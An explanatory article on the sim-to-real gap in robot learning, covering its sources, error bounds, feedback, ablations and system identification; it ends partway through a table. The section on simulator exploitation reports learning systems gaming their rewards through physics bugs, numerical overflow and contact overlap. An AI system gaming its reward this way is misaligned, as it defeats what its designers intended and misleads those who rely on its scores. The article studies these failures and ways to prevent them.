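# The sim-to-real gap: whether practice in simulation prepares a machine for its first real attempt

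## What the sim-to-real gap is and where it comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how well a robot or other machine does a task in a computer simulation and how well it does the same task in the physical world. Engineers often train machines in a simulator, a program that predicts what happens after each action, and then run the result on real hardware, where it commonly does worse. How much worse varies a great deal. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) write that training in simulation played a key part in drones beating human champions at racing, but warn that a behaviour learned in simulation can be dangerous to the robot and the people near it.

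### A gripper and a carton

Suppose a two-fingered robot hand has to lift a carton weighing 10 newtons (about one kilogram). Each finger presses on one side of the carton with a force F. Friction lets each finger carry a load of up to μF, where μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the finger grips the cardboard. The two fingers together can hold the carton up if 2μF ≥ 10.

Engineers commonly teach such a hand by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a score. The *state* is everything about the hand and the carton that affects what happens next, including their positions and speeds and the carton's weight and slipperiness. The hand has access to only part of the state, its *observation*, such as a camera image and force-sensor readings. An *action* is a command to the motors, in this case the force with which to squeeze. The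 *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An *episode* is one try at lifting, and it ends when the carton is up or on the floor. Similarly, in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot's episode ends when the robot reaches its goal or falls. A *reward* is a score for what happened. For example, the hand might earn 1 point for a carton that hangs at the right height and lose 0.02 points for each newton of squeeze, to discourage it from crushing the carton.

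At first the policy tries forces more or less at random. After each batch of episodes, the training program adjusts the network to make actions with better-than-expected results more probable, then runs another batch. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) explains that this update needs no equations for the physics, only sampled attempts and their scores. Errors in the simulator therefore carry over into the scores and from there into the policy.

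Suppose an engineer sets μ = 0.5 in the simulator. A squeeze of 9 N drops the carton and scores −0.18. A squeeze of 10 N just holds it and scores 0.80, while 15 N holds it comfortably and scores 0.70. Training settles on 10 N. But the real cardboard has μ = 0.4, so a real lift needs 12.5 N. At 10 N the fingers can carry only 8 N of the carton's weight, and it slides out of the hand. The learning worked correctly, since 10 N is the best force when μ is 0.5. The penalty on squeezing contributed to the failure by pushing the policy down to the smallest force that worked in simulation, which left no margin.

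### Why people train in simulation anyway

Real practice is slow, wears out hardware, and needs somebody to pick up the cartons. A simulator can run faster than real time, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that current ones simulate thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. Even at ordinary speed, a thousand simulated robots would collect about six weeks of continuous practice every hour. Safety is the other main reason to train in simulation, because a policy makes bad decisions early in training. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) cites the unbearable consequences of harmful actions and the shortage of real data as the reasons most reinforcement learning stays in simulators. Simulation also lets researchers repeat exactly the same scene, which makes it easier to compare two policies fairly.

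Doubts about training robots in simulation date back to at least the early 1990s, when some researchers were developing control programs by artificial evolution. They tested a population of programs, kept the best, varied them and tested again, which takes far more trials than a physical robot can easily run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. He argued that real sensors and motors differ from simulated ones, and that sensors return at best a fuzzy approximation of what they appear to measure.

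A few years later Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They measured the sensors and motors of a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved small neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or to seek a lamp. They did thirty evolutionary runs, some with no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, some with as much noise as they had measured, and some with twice that. Then they loaded the evolved networks into the real robot. With realistic noise the real behaviour was almost identical to the simulated one, and how close it came depended on the noise level. So Brooks's near certainty did not hold for this robot. But the experimenters judged the resemblance by eye, and they say that a Khepera, with its very accurate motors, is probably far easier to simulate than many other robots.

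### The reality gap and the performance gap

"The gap" can mean a difference between two worlds or a difference between two scores, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Aljalbout and colleagues give each its own definition. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, and it has two main parts:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

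$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The first line is the dynamics gap. T(· | s, a) stands for the probabilities of the possible next states when the machine takes action a in state s. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and 𝔼 averages over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The second line is the perception gap, which makes the same comparison for O(· | s), the probabilities of the possible sensor readings in state s. The gripper has a dynamics gap because the simulator predicts that the carton rises with the fingers when the hand lifts with 10 N, but the real carton slides down them.

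The *performance gap* belongs to one particular policy π. It compares that policy's average score in the two worlds:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} R_t\Big], \qquad G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|$$

J is the sum of the rewards R over an episode of length T, with later rewards weighted less by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The policy that squeezes with 10 N scores 0.80 in simulation and −0.20 in reality, a performance gap of 1.00. A policy that squeezes with 15 N scores 0.70 in both, so its performance gap is zero, even though the simulator's value of μ is just as wrong.

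This is why the performance gap can be small when the reality gap is large. The simulator's friction error changes the outcome only for forces between 10 and 12.5 N, so it does not affect a policy that stays outside that range. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot copy the world exactly and does not need to if the policy is robust to the differences. They also cite work in which a controller performed better with a model that was accurate near the high-scoring behaviours than with one that had the same accuracy everywhere.

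A small error in the simulator can also make a policy fail. If the real μ had been 0.49, the simulator would have been wrong by only 2 percent, but the 10 N policy would still have dropped the carton because its fingers could have supported no more than 9.8 N. An engineer therefore cannot tell how a given policy will perform from a measure of the simulator's realism.

The survey's stated objective for sim-to-real transfer (running a policy trained in a simulator in the physical world) seems too weak. The objective is to find the policy with the smallest performance gap between simulation and reality. If we read this literally, a robot hand that never closes its fingers meets the objective perfectly, because it scores zero in both. Engineers want a high real score, and the performance gap matters because it measures how well the simulated score predicts the real one.

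### Where the reality gap comes from

The reality gap comes from many flaws in a simulator rather than a single one. Aljalbout and colleagues break it into a long list, and most of the items could make the gripper drop its carton.

**Contact and friction.** To save computing time, most simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, let them touch at a few points, and use a simplified law of friction. Real cardboard bows inward under a fingertip, its friction changes with sliding speed, and the contact can switch between sticking and slipping. The gripper's trouble so far was a wrong number in a sound equation, which a good measurement would fix. A carton wall that dents is a harder problem, because no value of μ will make a rigid carton dent. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands that grasp with a chosen force, reports that most available simulators give up physical fidelity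 to keep the amount of computing reasonable. *Beyond Binary* (2026), also a study of robot hands, found that the simulator's estimates of shear, the part of the contact force that runs along the surface, were unreliable for the shape of the fingertips it used. This would matter a good deal to the gripper, because shear holds a carton up between two fingers. The team left shear out of the policy's input, both in simulation and on the hardware.

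**Motors and delay.** A typical simulator assumes that a motor delivers the commanded turning force at once and in full. Real motors have friction and inertia that the simulator may have wrong, and *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) contains a formula for the mismatch. It compares the real joint's response to the simulated one's:

$$\Delta P = \frac{I_{\text{sim}}\,s + D}{J_{\text{real}}\,s + d_{\text{real}}} - 1$$

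I and J are the simulated and real inertia, D and d are the simulated and real damping, and s is a frequency (not the state) that represents how quickly the motion changes. For fast motions the inertia terms dominate, and the expression approaches I/J − 1. So if a real finger has 25 percent more inertia than the simulated one, the same command produces 20 percent less acceleration. Lee adds that the force an electric motor can deliver typically falls as it turns faster. If a simulator allows full force at every speed, a policy trained in it can learn to command motions that the hardware cannot make.

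Delay also contributes to the gap. In many simulators, time stops while the policy computes its next action, so the delay is zero unless someone adds one. On a real machine, delays add up, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists them in perception, state estimation, running the policy, communication and the motors. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) measured a delay of 3 milliseconds on the command path alone for one robot leg, with a policy that chose a new action every 18 milliseconds. At that rate, a finger closing at 10 cm per second would travel almost 2 mm between decisions, which is enough to dent a carton.

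**Battery and wear.** The force a motor can produce depends on its supply voltage. A battery's voltage sags under load and varies with temperature and age, so a wheeled robot that lifts cartons well in the morning may lack the force for a quick lift in the afternoon. Simulators rarely model these voltage changes. Parts also change with use. The friction coefficient of the rubber finger pads may fall from 0.5 when an engineer measured it to 0.4 after some months of lifting.

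**Cameras and depth sensors.** Simulated cameras often have a perfect lens, and simulated depth sensors (which measure the distance to each point in view) often return the exact geometry plus a little random noise of constant size. Real depth readings become less precise with distance, vary with the surface, and are typically missing where the depth changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a carton. The robot uses that edge to place its fingers, so a policy that has practised only on clean edges may close them on the corner or miss the carton.

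**Numerical time steps.** Physical motion is continuous, but a simulator calculates it in steps. A dropped carton falls 49 mm in a tenth of a second. The simplest method moves the carton at its old speed during each step, then updates the speed. With 10-millisecond steps this gives 44 mm, and with 1-millisecond steps it gives 48.6 mm but takes ten times as much computation. Errors are worse in contact than in free fall. A finger moving at half a metre per second covers 5 mm in a 10-millisecond step, so it can be in front of a thin cardboard wall at one step and through it at the next. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that coarse steps can produce motion that looks plausible on screen but doesn't match what the real robot would do. Such errors can also build up over a long task.

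Part of the gap comes from software between the policy and the motor, such as filters, limits on how fast a command may change, and caps on current. Manufacturers often restrict access to this software, so the policy's designers may never have seen it. If the gripper's driver caps the current at a level that produces 11 N, a policy that has correctly learned to squeeze the carton with 12.5 N will still drop it. Laboratories add other protections, such as virtual walls that the arm may not cross or a routine that gently stops the robot when messages go missing. Simulators almost never include these, so the policy has had no practice with an arm that slows down for reasons unrelated to the policy's commands.

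Simulated people usually follow fixed paths and react in a few simple ways. A real worker might see a robot's carton tilt and reach in to steady it. The policy was never trained with a hand on the far side of the carton, and it may have learned behavior that works only if people stay out of the way.

### Zero-shot transfer, open loop and closed loop

Researchers speak of *zero-shot transfer* when they run a policy on the real task without having trained that policy on it. They may still have used real data to adjust the simulator, and usually they have. *Beyond Binary* did no training on the real task, but it used paired data from simulation and hardware to calibrate its touch sensors, measured the sensors' delay and built it into the simulator, and fitted the simulated motors to the real ones. Zero-shot transfer also doesn't mean that the machine succeeded on its *first attempt*, the first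 physical execution of a given policy on a given task, since a laboratory may report a success rate over many tries. The laboratory may also have been through several rounds already. The general recipe that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ends with testing the policy in reality, adjusting the simulator to what happened, and training again, so a policy that succeeds on its first attempt may have benefited from the failures of earlier ones.

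How a first attempt goes also depends on whether the machine can correct itself as it acts. A machine acts in *open loop* when it carries out a fixed plan without checking the results, and in *closed loop* when it adjusts each action to its sensor readings. In open loop, the gripper squeezes with 10 N, the carton slides out, and the arm completes the lift without it.

Suppose the robot now has a fingertip sensor that detects sliding, and a policy that adds 1 N of squeeze at each decision, every 18 milliseconds, while the carton slides. If μ stays at 0.4 during the slide, the carton speeds up until the squeeze passes 12.5 N, then slows and stops once the squeeze has reached 15 N. It slips about 4.5 mm in a little over a tenth of a second. The lift succeeds on the first attempt, although the simulator's value for μ is as wrong as before.

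Stopping the slip depends on the sensor detecting it quickly. If the policy starts to tighten the grip a tenth of a second after the slip begins, the same rule lets the carton slide about 33 mm before it stops, which is longer than many fingertips.

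## How small errors in a simulator become failures

The gripper dropped its carton because of one wrong number and one decision. Most tasks take many decisions, and small simulator errors in each can add up to a large error over the whole task. Training can make this worse because it favours policies that score well, including those that do so by exploiting faults in the simulator. Engineers also use simulation to choose between designs, and a feature the real machine needs may look optional there.

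### Errors that add up

If each single-step prediction of a simulator is nearly right, a result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's total score can differ between the simulator and reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh on how learning programs explore.

The lemma assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that, for every state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in *total variation*. This means that at most a share ε of the probability sits on the wrong outcomes. With ε = 0.01, the simulator has the right mix of outcomes for 99 out of 100 repetitions of an action. If V is the expected sum of a policy's rewards, with later ones discounted by γ, then

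$$\big|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}\big| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof is short. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two values from any starting state. The value of a state is the reward for this step plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so any difference comes from what happens next. The simulator may send the machine to the wrong next state. This affects at most a share ε of the probability, and it costs at most 1/(1−γ), because no state can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Even if the next state is right, the values from there on may differ by up to Δ. Therefore

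$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta$$

and solving for Δ gives the lemma. The square in the denominator is there because a longer task has more steps at which the simulator can go wrong, and more reward at stake each time it does.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An error of ε = 0.001 allows the simulated and real values to differ by up to 9.9 points, and an error of ε = 0.01 allows up to 99 points, almost the full range. For a policy that acts every 18 milliseconds, this discount factor corresponds to looking less than two seconds ahead.

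Lobel and Parr show that the classic bound is too pessimistic for large errors. Its proof charges for a fresh share ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the simulated and real probabilities still overlap, which is at least (1−ε)ᵗ after t steps. With ε = 0.01, at least 37 percent still overlaps after 100 steps. Their bound, with ε again as total variation, is

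$$\big|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.0 points when ε = 0.001 and about 50 when ε = 0.01. No smaller bound is possible, because there is a case that reaches it. For example, if a gripper earns 1 point for each step it holds a carton, and the carton never slips in the simulator, holding it is worth 100 points there. In reality the carton has a 1 percent chance of falling and breaking at each step, so holding it is worth about 50 points, half its value in the simulator.

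The loss can be twice as large for a policy trained in the simulator, because the simulator's estimate may be too low for the policy that is best in reality and too high for the one chosen in training. At ε = 0.001, the chosen policy could fall 18 points short of the best real one.

These figures are worst cases, and the lemma is a poor guide to most physics simulators, which typically predict a single next state. If a simulator puts a fingertip at 50.0 mm and the real finger stops at 50.1 mm, the total variation distance is already at its maximum, ε = 1. For continuous motion, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, recommend other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the predicted and real outcomes are. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust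 World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error anywhere with the average error over the states and actions that the policy meets in the simulator, but its constant is twice as large. Errors in places the policy never goes in the simulator then don't affect the bound.

### When feedback rescues a wrong model

In the lemma's worst case, the machine makes a mistake and never recovers, but a machine that checks its sensors can recover from many mistakes, as the gripper with a slip sensor did. Suppose a two-wheeled balancing robot is leaning x degrees from upright. Between one decision and the next, the lean grows by 20 percent unless the wheels apply a correction u, so the lean at the next decision is x' = 1.2x + u. In the simulator, the lean grows by only 10 percent, so the equation is x' = 1.1x + u.

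The robot starts with a lean of 1 degree. In the simulator, u = −1.1 brings it upright in one step, so the plan applies no control after that. If the real robot carries out this plan in open loop, its lean after the first step is 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 degrees. Without further correction, the lean grows by 20 percent at every step and reaches 0.1 × 1.2¹⁹, or about 3.2 degrees, after 20 steps.

If the robot now measures its lean before each decision and applies the same rule, u = −1.1x, the lean after each step is 1.2x − 1.1x = 0.1x. It falls from 1 degree to 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. A rule based on any modelled growth factor between 0.2 and 2.2 would eventually bring this robot upright, because the lean shrinks whenever the real and modelled factors differ by less than 1.

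*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used feedback to counter friction on a real arm that inserts pegs into holes and puts gears on shafts. The policy places a target slightly ahead of the gripper, and the arm pulls towards it like a spring. Friction that the simulator lacks can stop the gripper short of the target when the pull is too weak to overcome it. *IndustReal* therefore added each new movement to the previous target instead of the gripper's current position, so the pull builds up until the arm moves. Across 600 real trials, the policies succeeded 83 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the task, without any training on the real robot.

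Feedback cannot undo an irreversible step, though. If a robot hand drops and breaks a glass, no later action will mend it, even if the sensors registered the fall perfectly.

Delay can turn a good correction into a harmful one. If the balancing robot's reading of its lean arrives one decision late, the rule u = −1.1x makes the next lean equal to 1.2 times the current one minus 1.1 times the previous one. If the robot starts at 1 degree and makes no correction at the first step, its lean goes to 1.2, 0.34, −0.91, −1.47, −0.76, 0.70 and 1.68 degrees. It rocks from side to side in swings that grow by about 5 percent per step. A gentler rule, u = −0.5x, would steady the robot despite the delay, but it looks worse in a simulator without delay because it takes longer to bring the robot upright.

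In chaotic motion, such as turbulence in air, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that even a perfect model could not reproduce such motion exactly. Suppose an error doubles every tenth of a second. If a policy makes a correction every 18 milliseconds, the error grows only 13 percent between corrections, which the policy may well be able to handle. But a robot arm can't correct an object's path after throwing it, so an error of 1 mm at release grows to about a metre after one second.

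### When training finds the errors

The errors described so far affect a policy by accident. But training searches for high scores and keeps whatever behaviour raises them, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. This is called *simulator exploitation*.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks to swim. His simulator used a simple stepping method whose errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at high speed. Creatures he bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a bug in the collision code that threw them into the air.

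Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. With the longer steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force that pushed them out again made the robot vibrate across the floor. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and he got nearly perfect solutions almost at once. These solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded it as zero, which earned the best score for gentle braking. Policies for navigation robots have also learned to slide along simulated walls that would stop a real robot.

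Fixing one fault in a simulator may only expose the next. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search gave a result that broke a different physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit here, since evolutionary search is good at finding bugs that people have missed.

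These stories show that exploitation happens, but not how often, because the editors picked them from 90 submissions for being surprising. The exploitation in them is also easy to notice, since anybody watching a vibrating robot can see that something is wrong. *Factory* (2022), a paper on simulating contact for assembly, reports that simulator developers commonly see learning programs find and exploit any inaccuracy or instability.

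Exploitation is harder to spot in assembly, where the faults are small. Simulated parts in contact overlap slightly, because the simulator lets them sink into each other before it pushes them apart. Tang and colleagues worked with pegs that had 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance in their holes, so a 1 mm overlap exceeds the whole clearance. They measured the deepest overlap in each training episode. If the overlap exceeded 1 mm, they left the episode out of the learning update; otherwise, they scaled down its score by a smooth function of the depth. In tests of 5,000 simulated insertions per policy, policies trained with both measures succeeded in 85 to 88 percent of attempts, while those trained with only one or neither stayed under 40 percent.

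This result is weaker evidence of exploitation than it may seem. If the untreated policies had been successfully exploiting the simulator, they should have done well when every insertion counted and badly when only insertions with little overlap counted. They did badly on both measures. The experiment therefore shows only that, in simulation, policies learn insertion better when training discounts physically impossible episodes. Failures of this kind on real robots are difficult to diagnose. *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (2023) reports tests with six sizes of peg, in which the real robot sometimes failed to line the peg up with the hole. The paper suggests that overlap in the simulated contact, together with differences in the size of the parts, may have caused these failures, but it does not test this explanation.

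Dann and colleagues note that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Suppose a simulator wrongly records a carton as held when the fingers are in one position. In normal runs the hand passes through this position once in 100 steps, so an engineer who checks the simulator against those runs finds it 99 percent right. A policy trained in the simulator can learn to keep the fingers there, earning the reward for holding the carton at all 100 steps without ever picking it up in reality.

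Dann and colleagues, who write mainly about simulators learned from data, therefore propose that the engineer instead look for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, correct the simulator for that policy, and repeat. They prove that this search is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step, so the same kind of program that exploits the simulator can also be used to find its errors. But measuring the error takes real data from the places where the policy goes, which may include places where nobody wants to send a real robot.

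### The winner looks better than it is

Simulator errors can inflate a policy's score even without a bug. Suppose training produces 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true score of 60 out of 100. The simulator adds an independent error to each score, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The engineer chooses the candidate with the highest simulated score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen policy appears to score about 76 when its true score is 60.

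With 10 candidate policies, the winner would score about 8 points too high, and with a million, about 24. More search in the same simulator therefore raises the winning score without making the simulator more accurate. Rerunning the winner will not correct its score either if the error comes from the simulated physics rather than chance, because the same flaw will affect every run.

The example is extreme because real candidates are not all equally good. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner appears about 23 points better than the average candidate, and on average half of that advantage is real. So searching in a flawed simulator is still worth doing, but the winner's simulated score is a bad forecast of its real one. Similar policies, such as squeezing with 10.0 N and with 10.1 N, also tend to share their errors, so 1,000 policies may amount to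 far fewer independent draws. However, reinforcement learning moves step by step towards whatever scores well, which may take it to larger errors than random draws would.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the excess the *simulation optimization bias* and define it for training on several versions of a simulator at once:

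$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here ξ is one setting of the physics, such as a particular weight and friction, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy. Ĵₙ is the policy's average score over n settings drawn at random. The first term is the training score, averaged over many such draws. The second is the best average score that any policy could earn over all the settings. The difference cannot be negative, because training picks a policy that scores at least as well on the drawn settings as the truly best policy would, and the truly best policy's average over many draws is its true score. So training overestimates the best achievable score even when the errors in the settings are unbiased.

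For example, suppose the gripper works in a warehouse where half the cartons have a friction coefficient of 0.4 and half have 0.6. A squeeze of 12.5 N holds them all and scores 0.75. An engineer measures one carton, sets the simulator's friction to match and trains a policy. If that carton's coefficient is 0.4, the policy squeezes with 12.5 N and scores 0.75 in both the simulator and the warehouse. If it is 0.6, the policy squeezes with only 8.3 N. It scores 0.83 in simulation, but it drops half the cartons in the warehouse and averages 0.33 there. Averaged over both cases, the score is 0.79 in simulation and 0.54 in the warehouse, a gap of 0.25.

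If the engineer measures two cartons and trains one policy on both, the gap halves to 0.125. With four cartons it is 0.03. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, their estimate of how far a policy falls short of the best one shrinks on average as the number of simulated versions grows, and they use it to decide when to stop training. But averaging only removes errors that differ between versions, so adding more versions won't correct the error if all of them treat cartons as perfectly rigid.

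Another defence is to keep the search away from behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods that assume simulators are accurate for some behaviours, such as slow walking in which the robot is always balanced, and inaccurate for others, such as fast dynamic gaits. A few trials on the real robot train a second model to predict where the simulator is reliable, and the search then favours those behaviours. A four-legged robot learned to walk this way with about 10 real trials, and a six-legged robot with a damaged leg needed 25. However, the search passes over any fast gait that would work in reality but that the simulator gets wrong.

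### Design choices that a simulator cannot judge

Engineers often decide what a policy needs by removing one feature at a time, retraining in simulation and comparing the scores, a procedure called an ablation. Even for the gripper, this would mislead them, because a safety margin in the squeeze only lowers the simulated score and so seems unnecessary.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SimRetract*, ran ablations both in simulation and on a real robot, using a task from open surgery. A surgeon holds a retractor, the instrument that keeps a wound open, and a robot arm has to take it over without letting the tissue move. The team fine-tuned an existing robot-control network on 1,500 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. They then trained seven reduced versions, each without one feature of the design:

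- The *instrument mask* blacks out everything in the camera image except the retractor.
- *Smoothing* gives the arm a curved path and limits how fast its joints may turn.
- The *standoff* makes the last 3 cm of the approach a straight line.
- The *plane normal* is a measurement of the direction in which the flat side of the retractor's shaft faces.
- *Recovery episodes* are demonstrations that begin after a random push has moved the arm off its path.
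- *Input dropout* blanks the camera images at random during training, most often near the grasp.

The seventh version had the same mixture of demonstrations but only half as many starting positions.

Each version attempted 50 simulated handovers and 50 real ones. For the real ones, two surgeons each set up 25 positions of the retractor on an artificial abdomen, and the team recreated these positions from photographs for every version. The robot had one attempt at each grasp. The table lists the versions in order of simulated success. "Exposure kept" means the wound stayed open as the surgeon had set it.

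| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the real robot | Exposure kept on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without input dropout | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| Full design | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Without smoothing | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without plane normal | 84% | 76% | 58% |
| Without standoff | 84% | 68% | 36% |
| Half the starting positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
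| Without recovery episodes | 80% | 78% | 34% |

Removing the mask lowered the success rate by 6 points in simulation and 68 on the real robot. The drop in simulation was three handovers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The version without the mask ranked third of the eight in simulation but last on the real robot. In 29 of its 39 real failures, the robot touched the retractor or the surgeon's hand before it had begun to grasp.

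The simulated scene explains much of this. It had no artificial abdomen, no surgeon apart from a simplified hand, and no operating room around the table. The mask protects the policy from visual clutter, and the simulator had very little. Another thousand simulated trials would have made the estimate of 6 points more precise but no closer to 68. The result does depend on how Wang and colleagues trained the policy. They removed the background from the image rather than varying it widely in training, and a policy that had practised with thousands of backgrounds might have managed without a mask.

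Smoothing and the standoff showed a similar but smaller gap between simulation and reality. Smoothing was worth 8 points in simulation and 36 on the real arm, and the standoff was worth 10 and 22. Both leave room for the arm to drift from its commanded path. Wang and colleagues attribute such drift to errors in perception and to differences between the real and simulated controllers. The real camera's depth readings could be wrong by 7 to 10 mm at the distance from which it viewed the retractor. Removing recovery episodes had a similar effect in both settings, a loss of 14 points in simulation and 12 on the real robot.

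Recovery episodes mattered more for the exposure, whose survival rate fell from 78 to 34 percent without them. The simulator contained no tissue, so it could not measure this. It recorded how far the retractor moved and twisted after the handover, which was an unreliable substitute. Without the standoff, the retractor twisted less on average in simulation than with the full design (2.6 degrees against 3.8), but on the real robot the exposure survived less than half as often.

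Features unrelated to surgery can fail this way too. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. They first had a network imitate 150,000 simulated demonstrations. Their reference version processed camera images with DINOv3, an image network, and described arm movements as changes from the current position. They then changed one of these choices at a time, replacing either DINOv3 with SigLIP, another image network, or the changes in arm position with fixed target positions.

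In 100 simulated trials, the reference version succeeded 67 percent of the time, the SigLIP version 42 percent and the fixed-target version 45 percent. On the real robot, the reference version succeeded in 57 percent of 30 trials, while the other two each failed all 10 of theirs. Chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few trials, because if the SigLIP version's real success rate were 42 percent, it would fail ten times in a row only about four times in a thousand. When the robot started within reach of the bowl and only had to pick it up, the two altered versions succeeded in 58 and 62 percent of simulated trials, but in only 1 and 2 of 12 real ones.

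Here the simulator picked the right design, but two designs that failed completely in reality looked only moderately weak in simulation. Rayyan and colleagues think that DINOv3 represents shapes in a way that survives the change from simulated to real images, but they didn't test this separately. Their simulated scores may also be a little high, because they reported the best saved version of each network and chose it by its score on the same 100 simulated starting positions. Wang and colleagues avoided this by always using the last version.

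The simulator was a much better guide to another of the team's decisions. After the imitation stage, they trained the reference version further by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for picking up the bowl. Success rose from 67 to 83 percent in simulation and from 57 to 73 percent on the real robot. Most of the improvement came at the switch from walking to reaching, where the earlier version had tended to grasp from too far away. The simulator reproduced that problem, so practice there could fix it. With only 30 real trials, each real success rate has a standard error of 8 or 9 points, so the near-identical gains are partly luck.

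## System identification: fitting the simulator to the real machine

A simulator gives useful practice when it reproduces the problems the real machine will have. Engineers can make this more likely through *system identification*, which means measuring the machine and its surroundings and adjusting the simulator until it agrees with the measurements.

For the gripper, one simple measurement would have been enough. If the real μ is 0.4 and the hand squeezes the carton with 5 N while pulling upwards, the two fingers can pull with at most 2 × 0.4 × 5 = 4 N before they slip. The carton weighs 10 N, so it stays on the table while a force sensor in the wrist records the 4 N. Dividing 4 by 2 × 5 gives μ = 0.4, and a policy trained with that value would squeeze with 12.5 N.

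### Excite, record, fit

Most robots have too many unknown parameters to measure one at a time. In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) fitted 50 parameters for a four-legged robot, including the friction in each joint and under each foot, and 68 for a humanoid.

The procedure starts by making the machine move in ways that depend on the unknown numbers, which engineers call *exciting* it. Sensors record its state and the command it received at every step. A computer then tries many settings of the simulator. For each setting, it places the simulated robot in each recorded state, applies the recorded command, and compares the simulator's prediction with what the real robot did next:

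$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi}\sum_{t}\big\|f(s_t,a_t;\xi)-s_{t+1}\big\|^2$$

Here f is one step of the simulator, ξ is a setting of its physics, and the result is the setting with the smallest total squared error. The search program that Shin and colleagues used draws a batch of candidate settings, finds those with the smallest errors, and draws the next batch closer to them. It needs only the simulator's predictions, so it works even without a formula for how the error depends on each number in ξ.

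### Why a good fit can be wrong

Errors in two simulator parameters can cancel each other out. Suppose a robot pushes a block along a level floor with a force F. The block accelerates at F/m − μg, where m is its mass, μ is its coefficient of friction with the floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². If a 10 N push gives an acceleration of 3 m/s², different pairs of m and μ fit that measurement but predict different accelerations for a 20 N push.

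| Mass | Friction coefficient | Acceleration at 10 N | Acceleration at 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.71 | 3.0 m/s² | 13.0 m/s² |
| 2 kg | 0.20 | 3.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| 3 kg | 0.03 | 3.0 m/s² | 6.3 m/s² |

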